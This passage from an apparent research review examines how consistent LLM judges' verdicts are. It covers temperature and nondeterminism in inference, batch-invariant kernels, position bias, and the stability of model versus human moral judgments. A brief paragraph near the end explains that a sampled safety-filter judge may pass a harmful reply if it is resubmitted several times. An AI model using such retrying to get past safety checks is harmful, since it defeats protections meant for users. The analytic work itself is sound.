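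| Format | Gemma, T = 0.01 / 1 / 3 | Qwen, T = 0.01 / 1 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, verdict only | 0% / 1% / 7% | 2% / 4% / 16% |
| Direct comparison, explanation first | 1% / 4% / 14% | 6% / 10% / 34% |
| With reference answer, verdict only | 0% / 2% / 12% | 6% / 11% / 30% |
| With reference answer, explanation first | 4% / 10% / 27% | 10% / 16% / 45% |
| Separate scores, verdict only | 2% / 13% / 26% | 5% / 13% / 24% |
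| Separate scores, explanation first | 6% / 18% / 37% | 9% / 18% / 37% |

Disagreement rose with temperature in every row, but by very different amounts. As the temperature went from 0.01 to 1, disagreement hardly changed for Gemma's direct comparisons but rose from 2% to 13% for its separate scores. When two answers are tied or one point apart, a one-point change in either score can create or remove a winner. Comparing the answers directly avoids this problem, although the judge may then be consistent about a difference that is too small to matter.

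Both judges were less repeatable when they wrote an explanation before the verdict. This fits the account of reasoning as a series of random choices, each affecting the next. The comparison is most reliable for Gemma, because all its replies were readable at the two lower temperatures. Qwen followed the required format less often when it wrote an explanation, and at temperature 3 more than a third of its explained comparisons on MT-Bench had no readable verdict.

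Raising the temperature made verdicts vary more without making them better. Li and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with human labels on MT-Bench and with labels from GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro. Across all 24 combinations of judge, format, explanation and dataset, agreement was never higher at temperature 3 than at 0.01. After reading individual replies, they suggest that judges at high temperatures analyse the answers more thoroughly and become indecisive, and they recommend high temperatures where a judge needs to think deeply. Their agreement figures don't support that recommendation. Agreement usually fell only slightly between 0.01 and 1, so the main drawback of a temperature of 1 is lower repeatability.

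In the small scoring test described earlier, from *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, higher temperatures similarly scattered the scores but hardly changed the ranking of their averages. Lau also found that average scores were much the same at temperatures 0 and 1. At temperature 0, scores varied less for the two GPT models and not at all or barely for Gemini. The lower temperature did little to reduce variation for the two Claude models, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more at 0 than at 1. Lau states that none of the models was fully deterministic at temperature 0, which is hard to reconcile with the result for Gemini.

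Yagubyan reran every comparison ten times at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computers. Position bias could also explain many of them, if the answers were again in random order. GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on only seven tasks, with flip rates that averaged about 33% and reached 50% on one task. Even a deterministic judge that always picked the first answer would have an average flip rate of 38% over ten randomly ordered trials.

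An earlier experiment found no consistent effect of temperature above zero. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times at each of five temperatures. McDonald's omega, a measure of reliability, was 1 at temperature zero and between 0.42 and 0.80 at the other four. On the hard reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 lowered omega from 0.80 to 0.72 for Gemma 1.1 7B but raised it from 0.66 to 0.71 for Llama 3 8B. They infer that the best temperature depends on the judge and the task.

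More randomness is unlikely to have made Llama's verdicts more alike. The apparent increase in agreement probably arises because omega treats the letters A to E as points on a scale, as noted earlier. For Starling 7B, the third judge, omega on MT-Bench went from 0.64 to 0.48, 0.62 and 0.46 as the temperature rose in equal steps, which looks more like measurement noise than an effect of temperature. The study was one of the first to ask a judge the same question 100 times, but its numbers are not a good guide to how often verdicts change.

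### Measures that hardly move with temperature

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its two measures of inconsistency barely change with temperature. Neither measure compares two runs on an identical input, so this finding need not contradict the results above.

The first is intra-pair instability. The judge compares two answers once in each order, and the pair counts as unstable if the judge does not prefer the same answer both times or declare a tie both times. The second is weak total order violation. The judge compares every pair among six answers, again in both orders. The measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first would do badly on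 this measure even if it gave the same verdicts every time.

Sampling noise can raise or lower intra-pair instability. Suppose a noiseless judge decides 56% of pairs by content and 44% by position, and never declares a tie. Its instability is 44%. If a higher temperature then reverses each verdict with a probability of 10%, exactly one of a pair's two verdicts is reversed 18% of the time. This makes 18% of the pairs decided by content unstable, and 18% of the pairs decided by position look stable. The overall instability is now 0.56 × 0.18 + 0.44 × 0.82 = 46%, an increase of only two points, while the chance that two identical runs disagree has risen from zero to 18%.

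The 44% in this example is realistic. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues found inconsistency rates of 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model, 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. By the same arithmetic, moderate noise would make Llama look more consistent than it is.

Feng and colleagues also ran complete evaluations ten times and found that the overall scores were nearly identical. They take this as evidence that their measures capture how a judge reasons and depend little on sampling. But each overall score is an average over 9,750 pairs (15 for each of 650 questions), which can hide the noise in individual verdicts. Even if a judge tossed a coin for every verdict, its overall instability would typically vary by only half a percentage point from one evaluation to the next.

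### What makes a verdict unstable

How close the options are is the most plausible predictor of a changed verdict, since a judge with a slight preference should change its verdict more often than one with a strong preference. Feng and colleagues tested a similar idea with two sets of answers. In the easy set, the six answers to each question came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard set, and even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Because the answers swapped positions, these figures combine sampling noise with position bias, and both should have more influence when the answers are close.

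Schroeder and Wood-Doughty give a similar explanation for why omega was usually lower on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, than on BIG-Bench Hard. They think the SQuAD answers were hard to tell apart because nearly all of them were correct. This is less convincing, because on the typical BIG-Bench Hard question none of the five answers was correct, so correctness couldn't separate those either.

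The type of task probably matters too, though Yagubyan tested too few tasks to show how. Both judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge and role-play. On coding, the rates were 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini, and on reasoning they were 11% and 32%, respectively. On the two ethics tasks, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27%.

Yagubyan reports that task category accounts for about 31% of the variation in flip rates and concludes that task type matters much more than the choice of judge. But with ten categories and only 29 tasks, categories that had no effect would still account for about 32% of the variation between 29 flip rates on average, or 16% if each judge's result on each task counted as an independent observation. The differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge.

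Judgments seem to be more repeatable when the judge has a clear standard. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty gave the same three small judges the simpler job of marking answers to factual questions right or wrong, with the correct answer supplied. Omega rose to 0.99, and every judge marked about 4% of answers right. The high omega may overstate how repeatable a single run is, since by the Spearman–Brown formula a value of 0.99 for 100 runs corresponds to only 0.50 for one. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a reference answer did not make comparisons more repeatable. Most MT-Bench questions have no single correct answer, so a reference may just add another factor to the judgment.

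Larger and newer models are not consistently more repeatable. Of the three judges that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested, the newest was the most repeatable on both SummaC and MT-Bench, and the largest was the least. Gemma 3 27B was at least as repeatable as the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B in nearly every condition that Li and colleagues tested. Yagubyan's two judges had almost the same mean flip rate, but were unstable on different kinds of task. A company that wants to know how often its judge's verdicts change would therefore have to run the judge repeatedly on its own cases, with its own instructions.

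The effect of reasoning is less clear than the results for Gemma suggest. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried adding ten worked examples, an instruction to think step by step, or both to the prompt, and alpha on SummaC never changed by more than 0.015. Two of their judges reason before answering anyway, so the instruction may have made little difference to them, but that doesn't explain why Llama's alpha also hardly changed.

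There is little repeat data on the reasoning models of 2026. Some of the best available comes from the strict test of Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier, in which eight identical requests returned the same label in 91.1% of cases. With three possible labels, this means two runs disagreed on average on between 2% and 7% of the requests. Qwen3-32B's verdicts on MT-Bench differed between runs more than three times as often. But Opus was applying defined categories, while Qwen3 was choosing the better of two conversations, so the gap can't be attributed to progress in the models alone.

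Even on MT-Bench, the results are hard to reconcile. Repeated verdicts from Gemma and Qwen3-Next disagreed in 1% to 10% of direct comparisons at temperature 1, compared with at least 26% for Qwen3-32B at the lower temperature of 0.6. Qwen3-32B's long reasoning may explain the difference, because it creates far more points at which samples can diverge. But Llama 3.1 70B, which does not reason at length, had an even lower alpha than Qwen3-32B. The two experiments also used different instructions and selections of conversations. Running Qwen3-32B on the same cases with its long reasoning switched on and off would test the effect of reasoning directly.

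## Does setting the temperature to zero make a judge dependable?

Setting the temperature to zero makes most judges more repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee the same verdict every time, and a judge that never changes its verdict can still be wrong. At temperature zero, the model uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Verdicts can still vary because the computed logits can differ slightly between identical requests.

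### Why identical requests still get different replies

Computers store the numbers in a language model with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 too and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but each logit depends on very many such sums.

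The order of the additions can change because of other people's requests. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how the size of the batch affects the sums. Each operation runs on a graphics processor (GPU) as a small program, or kernel, that spreads the work over many cores. With a large batch, there is enough work for each core to do whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and add their partial results at the end. This changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the logits.

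Even at temperature zero, a repeated request can get a different reply because the server is also handling other users' requests, which the user can't control. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same replies. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejects the common explanation that the variation comes mainly from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

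Such small differences affect greedy decoding only when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the logit of "acceptable" is 0.001 higher than that of "unacceptable", and rounding can shift the gap by 0.002 in either direction. The judge may then call the daughter's lie acceptable in one run and unacceptable in the next. If the gap is 1, rounding this small doesn't change the verdict at temperature zero.

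*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of models as safety evaluators, found that some judges changed their preference between two replies when rerun at temperature zero. The paper suggests that this may not be a fault, since a judge that changes its vote after such a small disturbance must have found the two replies about equally safe. It recommends averaging the results of repeated runs.

This interpretation works best when the judge writes its verdict first. In a chain of thought, the near-tie can be between words that have nothing to do with how close the case is. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were always the same. Then 992 replies gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but the model was then continuing two different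 texts. In a judge's reasoning, such a harmless difference can lead to a different verdict, much as an opening bracket changed the likely answer in the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues.

Longer reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge. If they had a one-in-1,000 chance of diverging at each token, they would diverge in about 1% of ten-token replies and 39% of 500-token replies. A judge that reasons at length can therefore change its verdict at temperature zero even when the case is not close.

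### Fixing the order of the sums

Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest operation to convert is attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. The usual kernels divide this work into as many blocks as will keep the GPU busy. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the block size instead, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

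Batch-invariant software runs more slowly. On one GPU, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with the standard version of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a similar program. The average slowdown was 34% with two types of attention kernel, and between 45% and 55% with a third. In 50 trials, the ordinary mode gave as many as 18 different outputs on a single test, while the deterministic mode gave only one on each test.

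Much of this work is for reinforcement learning, where small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it can disrupt training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a training run was 2.4 times slower when the two had to match exactly. A judge needs only repeatable text generation, so its slowdown should be closer to the figures from LMSYS.

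Batch-invariant kernels don't fix everything. Large models are often split across several GPUs, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that the number of GPUs also affects the order of the sums. The same request can therefore get a different greedy reply on a server that uses a different number of GPUs. vLLM's documentation page *batch invariance* lists support for only Nvidia's H100, H200, B100 and B200 data-centre chips. Anyone who uses a judge through a company's online service also depends on that company to install the kernels.

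### A test with nearly tied answers

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to learn whether a model can tell from an unfinished solution to an arithmetic problem if the final answer will be right. They first had to show that the model's judgments were repeatable, and they set the required levels of repeatability in advance. The model failed to meet them in both attempts, so they never tested the original question.

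In the first attempt, Zhu and Zhang had Qwen3.7-Plus judge four partial solutions to each problem at temperature zero. The model answered A or B, and they used the probabilities of the two letters to estimate the judge's confidence that each solution was correct. They ranked the four solutions by these estimates, then repeated part of the test in the same session. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation), below the 0.90 they had required.

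The estimates had hardly moved, with a median change of 0.7 percentage points. The rankings were unstable because the solutions usually differed too little to rank. On 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all incorrect, and the median gap between the two closest estimates was about 0.0000000003, so even a tiny disturbance could reverse their order. More runs would not have helped much, because averaging reduces noise but can't put exactly tied solutions in a meaningful order. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design with 500 samples for every judgment, or 748,000 calls in total, and it missed the required level in all 500 simulations.

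In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten solutions in a single reply. Zhu and Zhang repeated 100 requests, identical down to the byte, at least 24 hours later. The ranking stayed the same for 78 of them, short of the required 99%. In half of the 22 changed rankings, the only difference was that two neighbouring solutions had swapped places. The top solution stayed the same for 95 requests, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their relative order. The judge would therefore have been unreliable for a user who needed the complete ranking, but more dependable for one who wanted only the best solution.

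Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task was a worst case, so the 78% figure is a poor guide to how often a judge would change its choice between two clearly different answers. Their follow-up experiments are more widely useful because they help explain where the variation comes from.

Waiting overnight barely changed how often the runs agreed. When Zhu and Zhang replayed the 100 requests five times on each of two days, the median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. A second round over five days again showed a gap of half a point. An unannounced overnight model update therefore probably doesn't explain the first result.

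Changing provider didn't solve the problem either. The median same-day agreement on full rankings was 74.0% for a Mistral model, 77.5% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 85.0% for GPT-4.1 and 87.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some providers return a code that identifies the system configuration behind a reply, but these codes were little help. DeepSeek's code never changed, even though about 12% of its rankings did. OpenAI's took 19 different values in one day, and replies with the same code agreed no more often than replies with different ones.

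Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight judge on their own server, with vLLM's batch-invariant kernels switched on. When the server handled one request at a time, two runs disagreed on 1.28% of the readable rankings. With eight streams of other requests in the background, they disagreed on 10.75%, nearly as often as with DeepSeek's model. Server load can therefore cause almost as much instability as there is in a commercial service, although Zhu and Zhang do not claim that load is the cause there.

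Batch-invariant kernels should have prevented this, and it is unclear why they didn't. One possible reason is that the server's RTX 4090-class card is not on vLLM's list of supported chips, so the kernels may work better on other hardware.

### Judges that don't run at temperature zero

A judge may also run at a nonzero temperature without its users noticing. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool uses a judge to decide whether a model passes or fails each item, but did not set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On items near the line between pass and fail, disagreement among the judge's verdicts reached about 50% over 20 identical runs, so on the worst of these items the tested model was about as likely to pass as to fail.

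Setting the temperature to zero reduced the changes in verdicts but did not eliminate them. Tamba also restricted the judge to the single most probable token at every step, which leaves nothing to sample, yet the verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed between runs. Because the test used only borderline items, it shows that verdicts can change, but not how often they do in a complete evaluation. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report how often the judge's verdicts change between runs alongside the scores, which would have exposed the missing setting.

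Some models can't be set to a temperature of zero. According to Tamba, Anthropic has withdrawn the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Zhu and Zhang found one provider that accepted only a temperature of 0.6. Users of such models can't lower the temperature to reduce variation, but they can measure the variation by repeating requests.

A provider's documentation also doesn't prove that a setting works. Zhu and Zhang found four instances in which a service behaved differently from its documentation. One model exceeded a supposedly fixed limit on reply length 39-fold. A user who needs greedy decoding should therefore send some requests several times and compare the replies.

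### Stable judges that are wrong

Judges at temperature zero are far steadier on ordinary comparisons than when they rank nearly tied solutions. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature zero in March and April 2026, and ran 16 of them three to five times on the same cases. Krippendorff's alpha across the repeats averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct answers. Both averages are far above the alphas Haldar and Hockenmaier found on MT-Bench with sampling on, though the models and instructions also differed.

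These results describe judges that did little or no reasoning. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where the provider allowed it, partly because long reasoning could use up the space for the verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a reasoning allowance of 128 tokens, and MiniMax M2.7 had no option to turn reasoning off. Norman and colleagues make no claim about the same models with reasoning turned on, which could well be less repeatable because long reasoning contains more near-ties.

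Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge but also one of the least accurate. On MT-Bench, it had an alpha of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192. Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the win rate of the answer shown first is from 50%. If there are no ties, 0.192 means that the judge chose the same position about 69% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

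The contrast is sharper on JudgeBench, where the verdicts can be right or wrong.

| Judge | Alpha across repeats | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places | Kappa with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| GLM-5 | 0.840 | 22.7% | 0.596 |

Someone who chose a judge by repeatability alone would have picked Qwen, which was only slightly more repeatable than Claude and agreed with the correct labels far less. GLM-5 was the least repeatable judge on JudgeBench, but its kappa was twice Qwen's.

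If the answers always appear in the same order, a judge with position bias looks consistent at temperature zero. The temperature setting doesn't cause the bias, and sampling wouldn't remove it. The labels can cause a similar problem. In an early version of their test, Zhu and Zhang swapped the meanings of the letters A and B, so that the letter for "correct" meant "incorrect". The judge's ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median rank correlation of −0.63. They then asked every question both ways and averaged the results.

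Another experiment by Zhu and Zhang shows that a judge can repeat the same obvious errors. They gave the judge sets of ten solutions, one correct and nine with a deliberate arithmetic slip, and had it rank each set four times within minutes. In comparisons between the correct solution and a flawed one, it put the correct one first about 88% of the time. The four rankings disagreed on only 19 of the 765 pairs. The judge must therefore have put at least 80 pairs in the wrong order all four times, so repeating the test would have revealed only a small part of its mistakes.

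### One path out of many

Greedy decoding hides the probability of the verdict. If the judge gives its verdict without reasoning, this hides only how close the decision was. A judge that would answer "acceptable" with probability 0.51 at a temperature of 1 gives the same greedy verdict as one that would do so with probability 0.99. The greedy verdict is still the more probable of the two possible verdicts, unless their probabilities are so close that rounding decides.

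With a chain of thought, the greedy verdict can be the less probable one. Suppose the judge begins its reasoning about the daughter in one of three ways. In 40% of sampled runs it starts with the father's comfort, in 30% with his right to the truth, and in 30% with the value of honesty. The first opening leads to "acceptable" 95% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The overall probability of "acceptable" is

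0.40 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.44

so most sampled runs would condemn her. Greedy decoding starts with the father's comfort every time, because that is the most probable opening, and will usually go on to find her conduct acceptable. It picks the most probable next token at each step, which is different from picking the most probable verdict.

Setting the temperature to zero does not seem to make judges much less accurate on average. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's results, turning sampling off lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with a single sampled run. However, the repeatability of the judgments can make them look more certain than they are.

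Reproducibility is the best argument for greedy decoding. If a company rejects a job applicant or blocks a reply because of a judge's verdict, an auditor may want to run the judge again and get the same result. Less random variation also makes it easier to find a fault in the instructions or compare two versions of a system.

However, reproducibility doesn't require a temperature of zero. LMSYS added a way to repeat sampled replies exactly. The software uses a seed to compute a random-looking number for each token, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. The same input and seed then always produce the same reply, as long as the deterministic kernels are also on, while different seeds still produce different replies. A researcher could run a judge with ten seeds and publish the seeds so that others can reproduce all ten verdicts. This avoids Schroeder and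 Wood-Doughty's objection that a fixed seed shows only one sample. If the researcher only needs a record of what the judge wrote, saving the text is enough.

A greedy run takes about as much compute as a sampled run of the same length, so any compute saving comes from running the judge only once. Running it once is reasonable for a judge that answers without reasoning, because a single greedy run gives its more probable verdict, while sampling might need many runs to find it. But if a judge reasons first, one run at any temperature produces only one of the arguments it might have made.

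Greedy decoding also makes a safety filter harder to get past by retrying. Someone who resubmits a harmful reply unchanged will rarely get a different verdict, whereas a sampled judge may let it through after a few tries. But if the greedy judge wrongly passes a harmful reply, it will do so nearly every time, and anyone who discovers the error can keep exploiting it.

For moral questions, the split between verdicts may be as informative as the verdict. In the invented results used earlier, the judge's verdicts were split on the daughter but unanimous on the shopper who handed back extra change. At temperature zero, the judge could return "acceptable" for both in every run, and readers couldn't tell from those verdicts that the two cases had differed.

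## How stable are repeated moral verdicts, and how stable are people's?

Language models usually give the same verdict when they judge the same moral case twice, and so do people who judge it again a week later. Both change their verdicts more often on contested cases than on clear ones. But these findings come from different kinds of test, and researchers disagree about whether a model has any settled moral view that repeated verdicts could reveal.

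### Everyday dilemmas

Two large repeat studies use posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A judge can blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and Van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 of these posts. Each model judged every post three times (GPT-4 twice) with the same instructions and its default settings, which included a low but nonzero temperature. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.89 for Claude Haiku and 0.85 for GPT-4, but only 0.41 for Gemma 7B and 0.37 for Llama 2 7B.

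We can't tell from these alphas how many verdicts changed, because they don't seem to count every mismatch equally. If they did, the alpha between Claude Haiku and Mistral 7B would be at least about −0.45, given how often each model used each label, even if the two disagreed on every post, but the reported value is −0.64. The calculation probably treated the five labels as points on a scale, as the omega calculation did with the letters A to E in Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's study.

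The follow-up study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), is easier to interpret. Four newer models judged 2,939 posts three times each at a temperature of 0.4. Another model also edited the posts. Some edits were trivial, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence. Others retold the story from a different viewpoint.

| Model | Not the same verdict in all three runs | Chance that two runs disagree (approximate) | Changed after a trivial edit | Changed after a new viewpoint |
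|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 3% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

The second column of figures follows from the first. When one of three verdicts differs from the other two, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, and the three verdicts were rarely all different.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits changed verdicts about as often as sampling noise did, but they measured the two differently. Their noise figure, in the first column, counts a post if its three verdicts were not all the same. For edits, they compared a single verdict on the edited post with the most common verdict on the original. The second column is a fairer comparison, and by that measure sampling noise could explain all of DeepSeek's changes after trivial edits but less than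 half of GPT-4.1's.

### Clear and contested cases

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, tested whether models' choices are divided in the cases where people would expect them to be. They had 28 models choose between two actions in 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In one clear scenario, a driver can stop for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill woman in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

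Scherrer and colleagues presented each scenario in six forms (three wordings, each with the actions in both orders). At temperature 1, each model answered each form five times for clear scenarios and ten times for ambiguous ones. The overall split in answers therefore combines sampling noise with the effects of wording and order. To separate the two, Scherrer and colleagues also measured the entropy of answers within each form and the consistency of answers across forms.

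Most models favoured the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were undecided in the ambiguous ones. Some of the smallest models looked undecided even in the clear scenarios, though the reasons differed between models. Three small OpenAI models gave fairly steady answers to each form of the question but changed their answers between forms. Three small models from Google and BigScience were inconsistent within a single form, so sampling noise contributed more to their apparent indecision.

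Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had clear preferences in most of the ambiguous scenarios. Their answers split about 80 to 20 on average. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave some of these models firm preferences that carried over to ambiguous cases. Some of the scenarios may also have been less ambiguous than intended. Three annotators per scenario confirmed that the clear ones were clear, but Scherrer and colleagues describe no similar check that people were divided on the ambiguous ones.

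The scoring also made some models look more undecided than they were. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a scenario, the researchers recorded an even split for that form, so a model that failed to follow the instructions would look the same as one that found the choice difficult.

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused these scenarios but varied the question type. Most models gave matching answers across question types in the clear scenarios, but answers matched much less often in the ambiguous ones. Because the study didn't repeat identical questions, it shows that answers depend more on the form of the question in ambiguous scenarios, but not that sampling noise is higher there.

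Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the entropy of 14 repeated verdicts on each of the Reddit posts and compared it with how often the verdict changed when they edited the post. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.49, depending on the model, so posts that received mixed verdicts on repetition were also somewhat more likely to receive a new verdict after an edit.

They also found that verdicts blaming nobody changed in 54% of edited versions and verdicts blaming everybody in 51%, compared with 9% for verdicts blaming the other party. They take this as a sign of real moral ambiguity. But the models blamed the other party in more than half of all cases, and rare verdicts usually change more often than common ones even if the changes are random. A judge that redrew each verdict at random according to the overall frequencies would rarely draw the same rare verdict again.

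Similar tests exist for refusals, where a model decides whether to comply with a possibly harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt with five random seeds. Depending on the model, the decision changed at least once for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature zero and for 12% to 24% at temperature 1. If every reply either refused or complied, two runs would have disagreed on roughly 2% to 7% of prompts at temperature zero and 5% to 14% at temperature 1. Seeds shouldn't affect replies at temperature zero, so the changes there probably come from the rounding and batching effects described earlier.

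Most prompts got consistent refusals, and the changes were concentrated in a smaller group that the paper calls borderline. But the paper identifies these prompts by the model's mixed replies, so people might find some of them plainly harmful or plainly harmless.

### Asking people again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as age-related life expectancy after the transplant, time on the waiting list and the number of elderly relatives who depended on them. In the larger of two studies, participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in varying order.

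For each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues measured how often a person made their usual choice, which is 100% minus the flip rate. Among the 52 people they analysed, the average flip rate was 0.4% to 1.0% on the three clear pairs and 12.1% to 14.2% on the three contested ones. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

On each contested pair, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice than when they kept to it (13.7 versus 9.1 seconds on one pair), so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes.

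People still agreed with themselves much more than with each other. On the most evenly split pair, 53% of choices went to one patient and 47% to the other, so two people chosen at random would disagree about half the time. Given the average flip rate of 13.6%, two answers from the same person would disagree at most about a quarter of the time.

The smaller study shows how hard it is to predict which cases will divide people. Boerstler and colleagues designed three pairs of patients to divide the participants, but only one pair did so by their criterion of less than 75% agreement. This is a reason for caution about the ambiguous scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues used.

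Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested harder choices with a longer gap between answers. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should kill the one, and did so again six to eight days later. Only the characters' names changed, which made participants less likely to remember the dilemmas.

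The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 11% moved to or from the midpoint, labelled "neither". About a quarter of the ratings would therefore have changed if the scale had offered only those three verdicts.

Ratings were more stable on some dilemmas than on others. On a dilemma about a transplant, 8% of ratings crossed the midpoint, compared with 20% on another. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements were about as stable as judgments of such dilemmas, so the instability is probably not limited to stories about killing one person to save five.

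Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little evidence that the changes were improvements that came from thinking about the dilemmas and finding better reasons. In a third round a week later, people who had changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds because of reflection or discussion, and these participants accounted for less than a fifth of the changed verdicts.

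### Why the percentages are hard to compare

GPT-4.1's verdicts differed between two runs on about 3% of Reddit posts, while a quarter of people's verdicts on the sacrificial dilemmas changed after a week. The cases were different, and many of the Reddit posts may have been easy, so this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 has firmer moral views than people do.

The tests also measure different things, even on identical cases. A person may remember the first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which makes their judgment look more stable than it is. A model normally has no access to its earlier answers when it is called again.

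On the other hand, a person can change between the two tests. They might talk to a friend, lose a relative or be in a worse mood. A fixed model does not change between calls. A closer human equivalent would be to ask someone a question, erase their memory of it, return them to exactly the state they were in before and ask again.

Users can also make a model's verdicts more consistent by lowering the sampling temperature, a setting with no equivalent in people, but this doesn't make the verdicts better justified.

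Comparing clear cases with contested ones is more informative than comparing models with people. Boerstler and colleagues found that the same people, under the same conditions, were much less stable on contested choices than on clear ones. Researchers can make the same comparison in models by repeating each case at a fixed temperature, as long as someone other than the model decides which cases are contested.

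### A stable preference with noise

One explanation for mixed verdicts is that the judge has a stable preference but expresses it with some random error. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a model of such choices in the 1920s. Each option has a utility, a number that represents how much the chooser favours it. The utility varies randomly around a fixed average, and the chooser picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the utilities vary independently and follow normal distributions, the probability of preferring x to y is

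P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where μ is the average utility of an option, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

Suppose the judge must choose what the daughter should do, and both standard deviations are 1. If the average utility of telling the lie is 0.4 higher than that of changing the subject, the judge prefers the lie in 61% of runs. If the gap is 2.3, it prefers the lie in about 95%. Mixed verdicts are therefore what one would expect if a judge slightly prefers one option.

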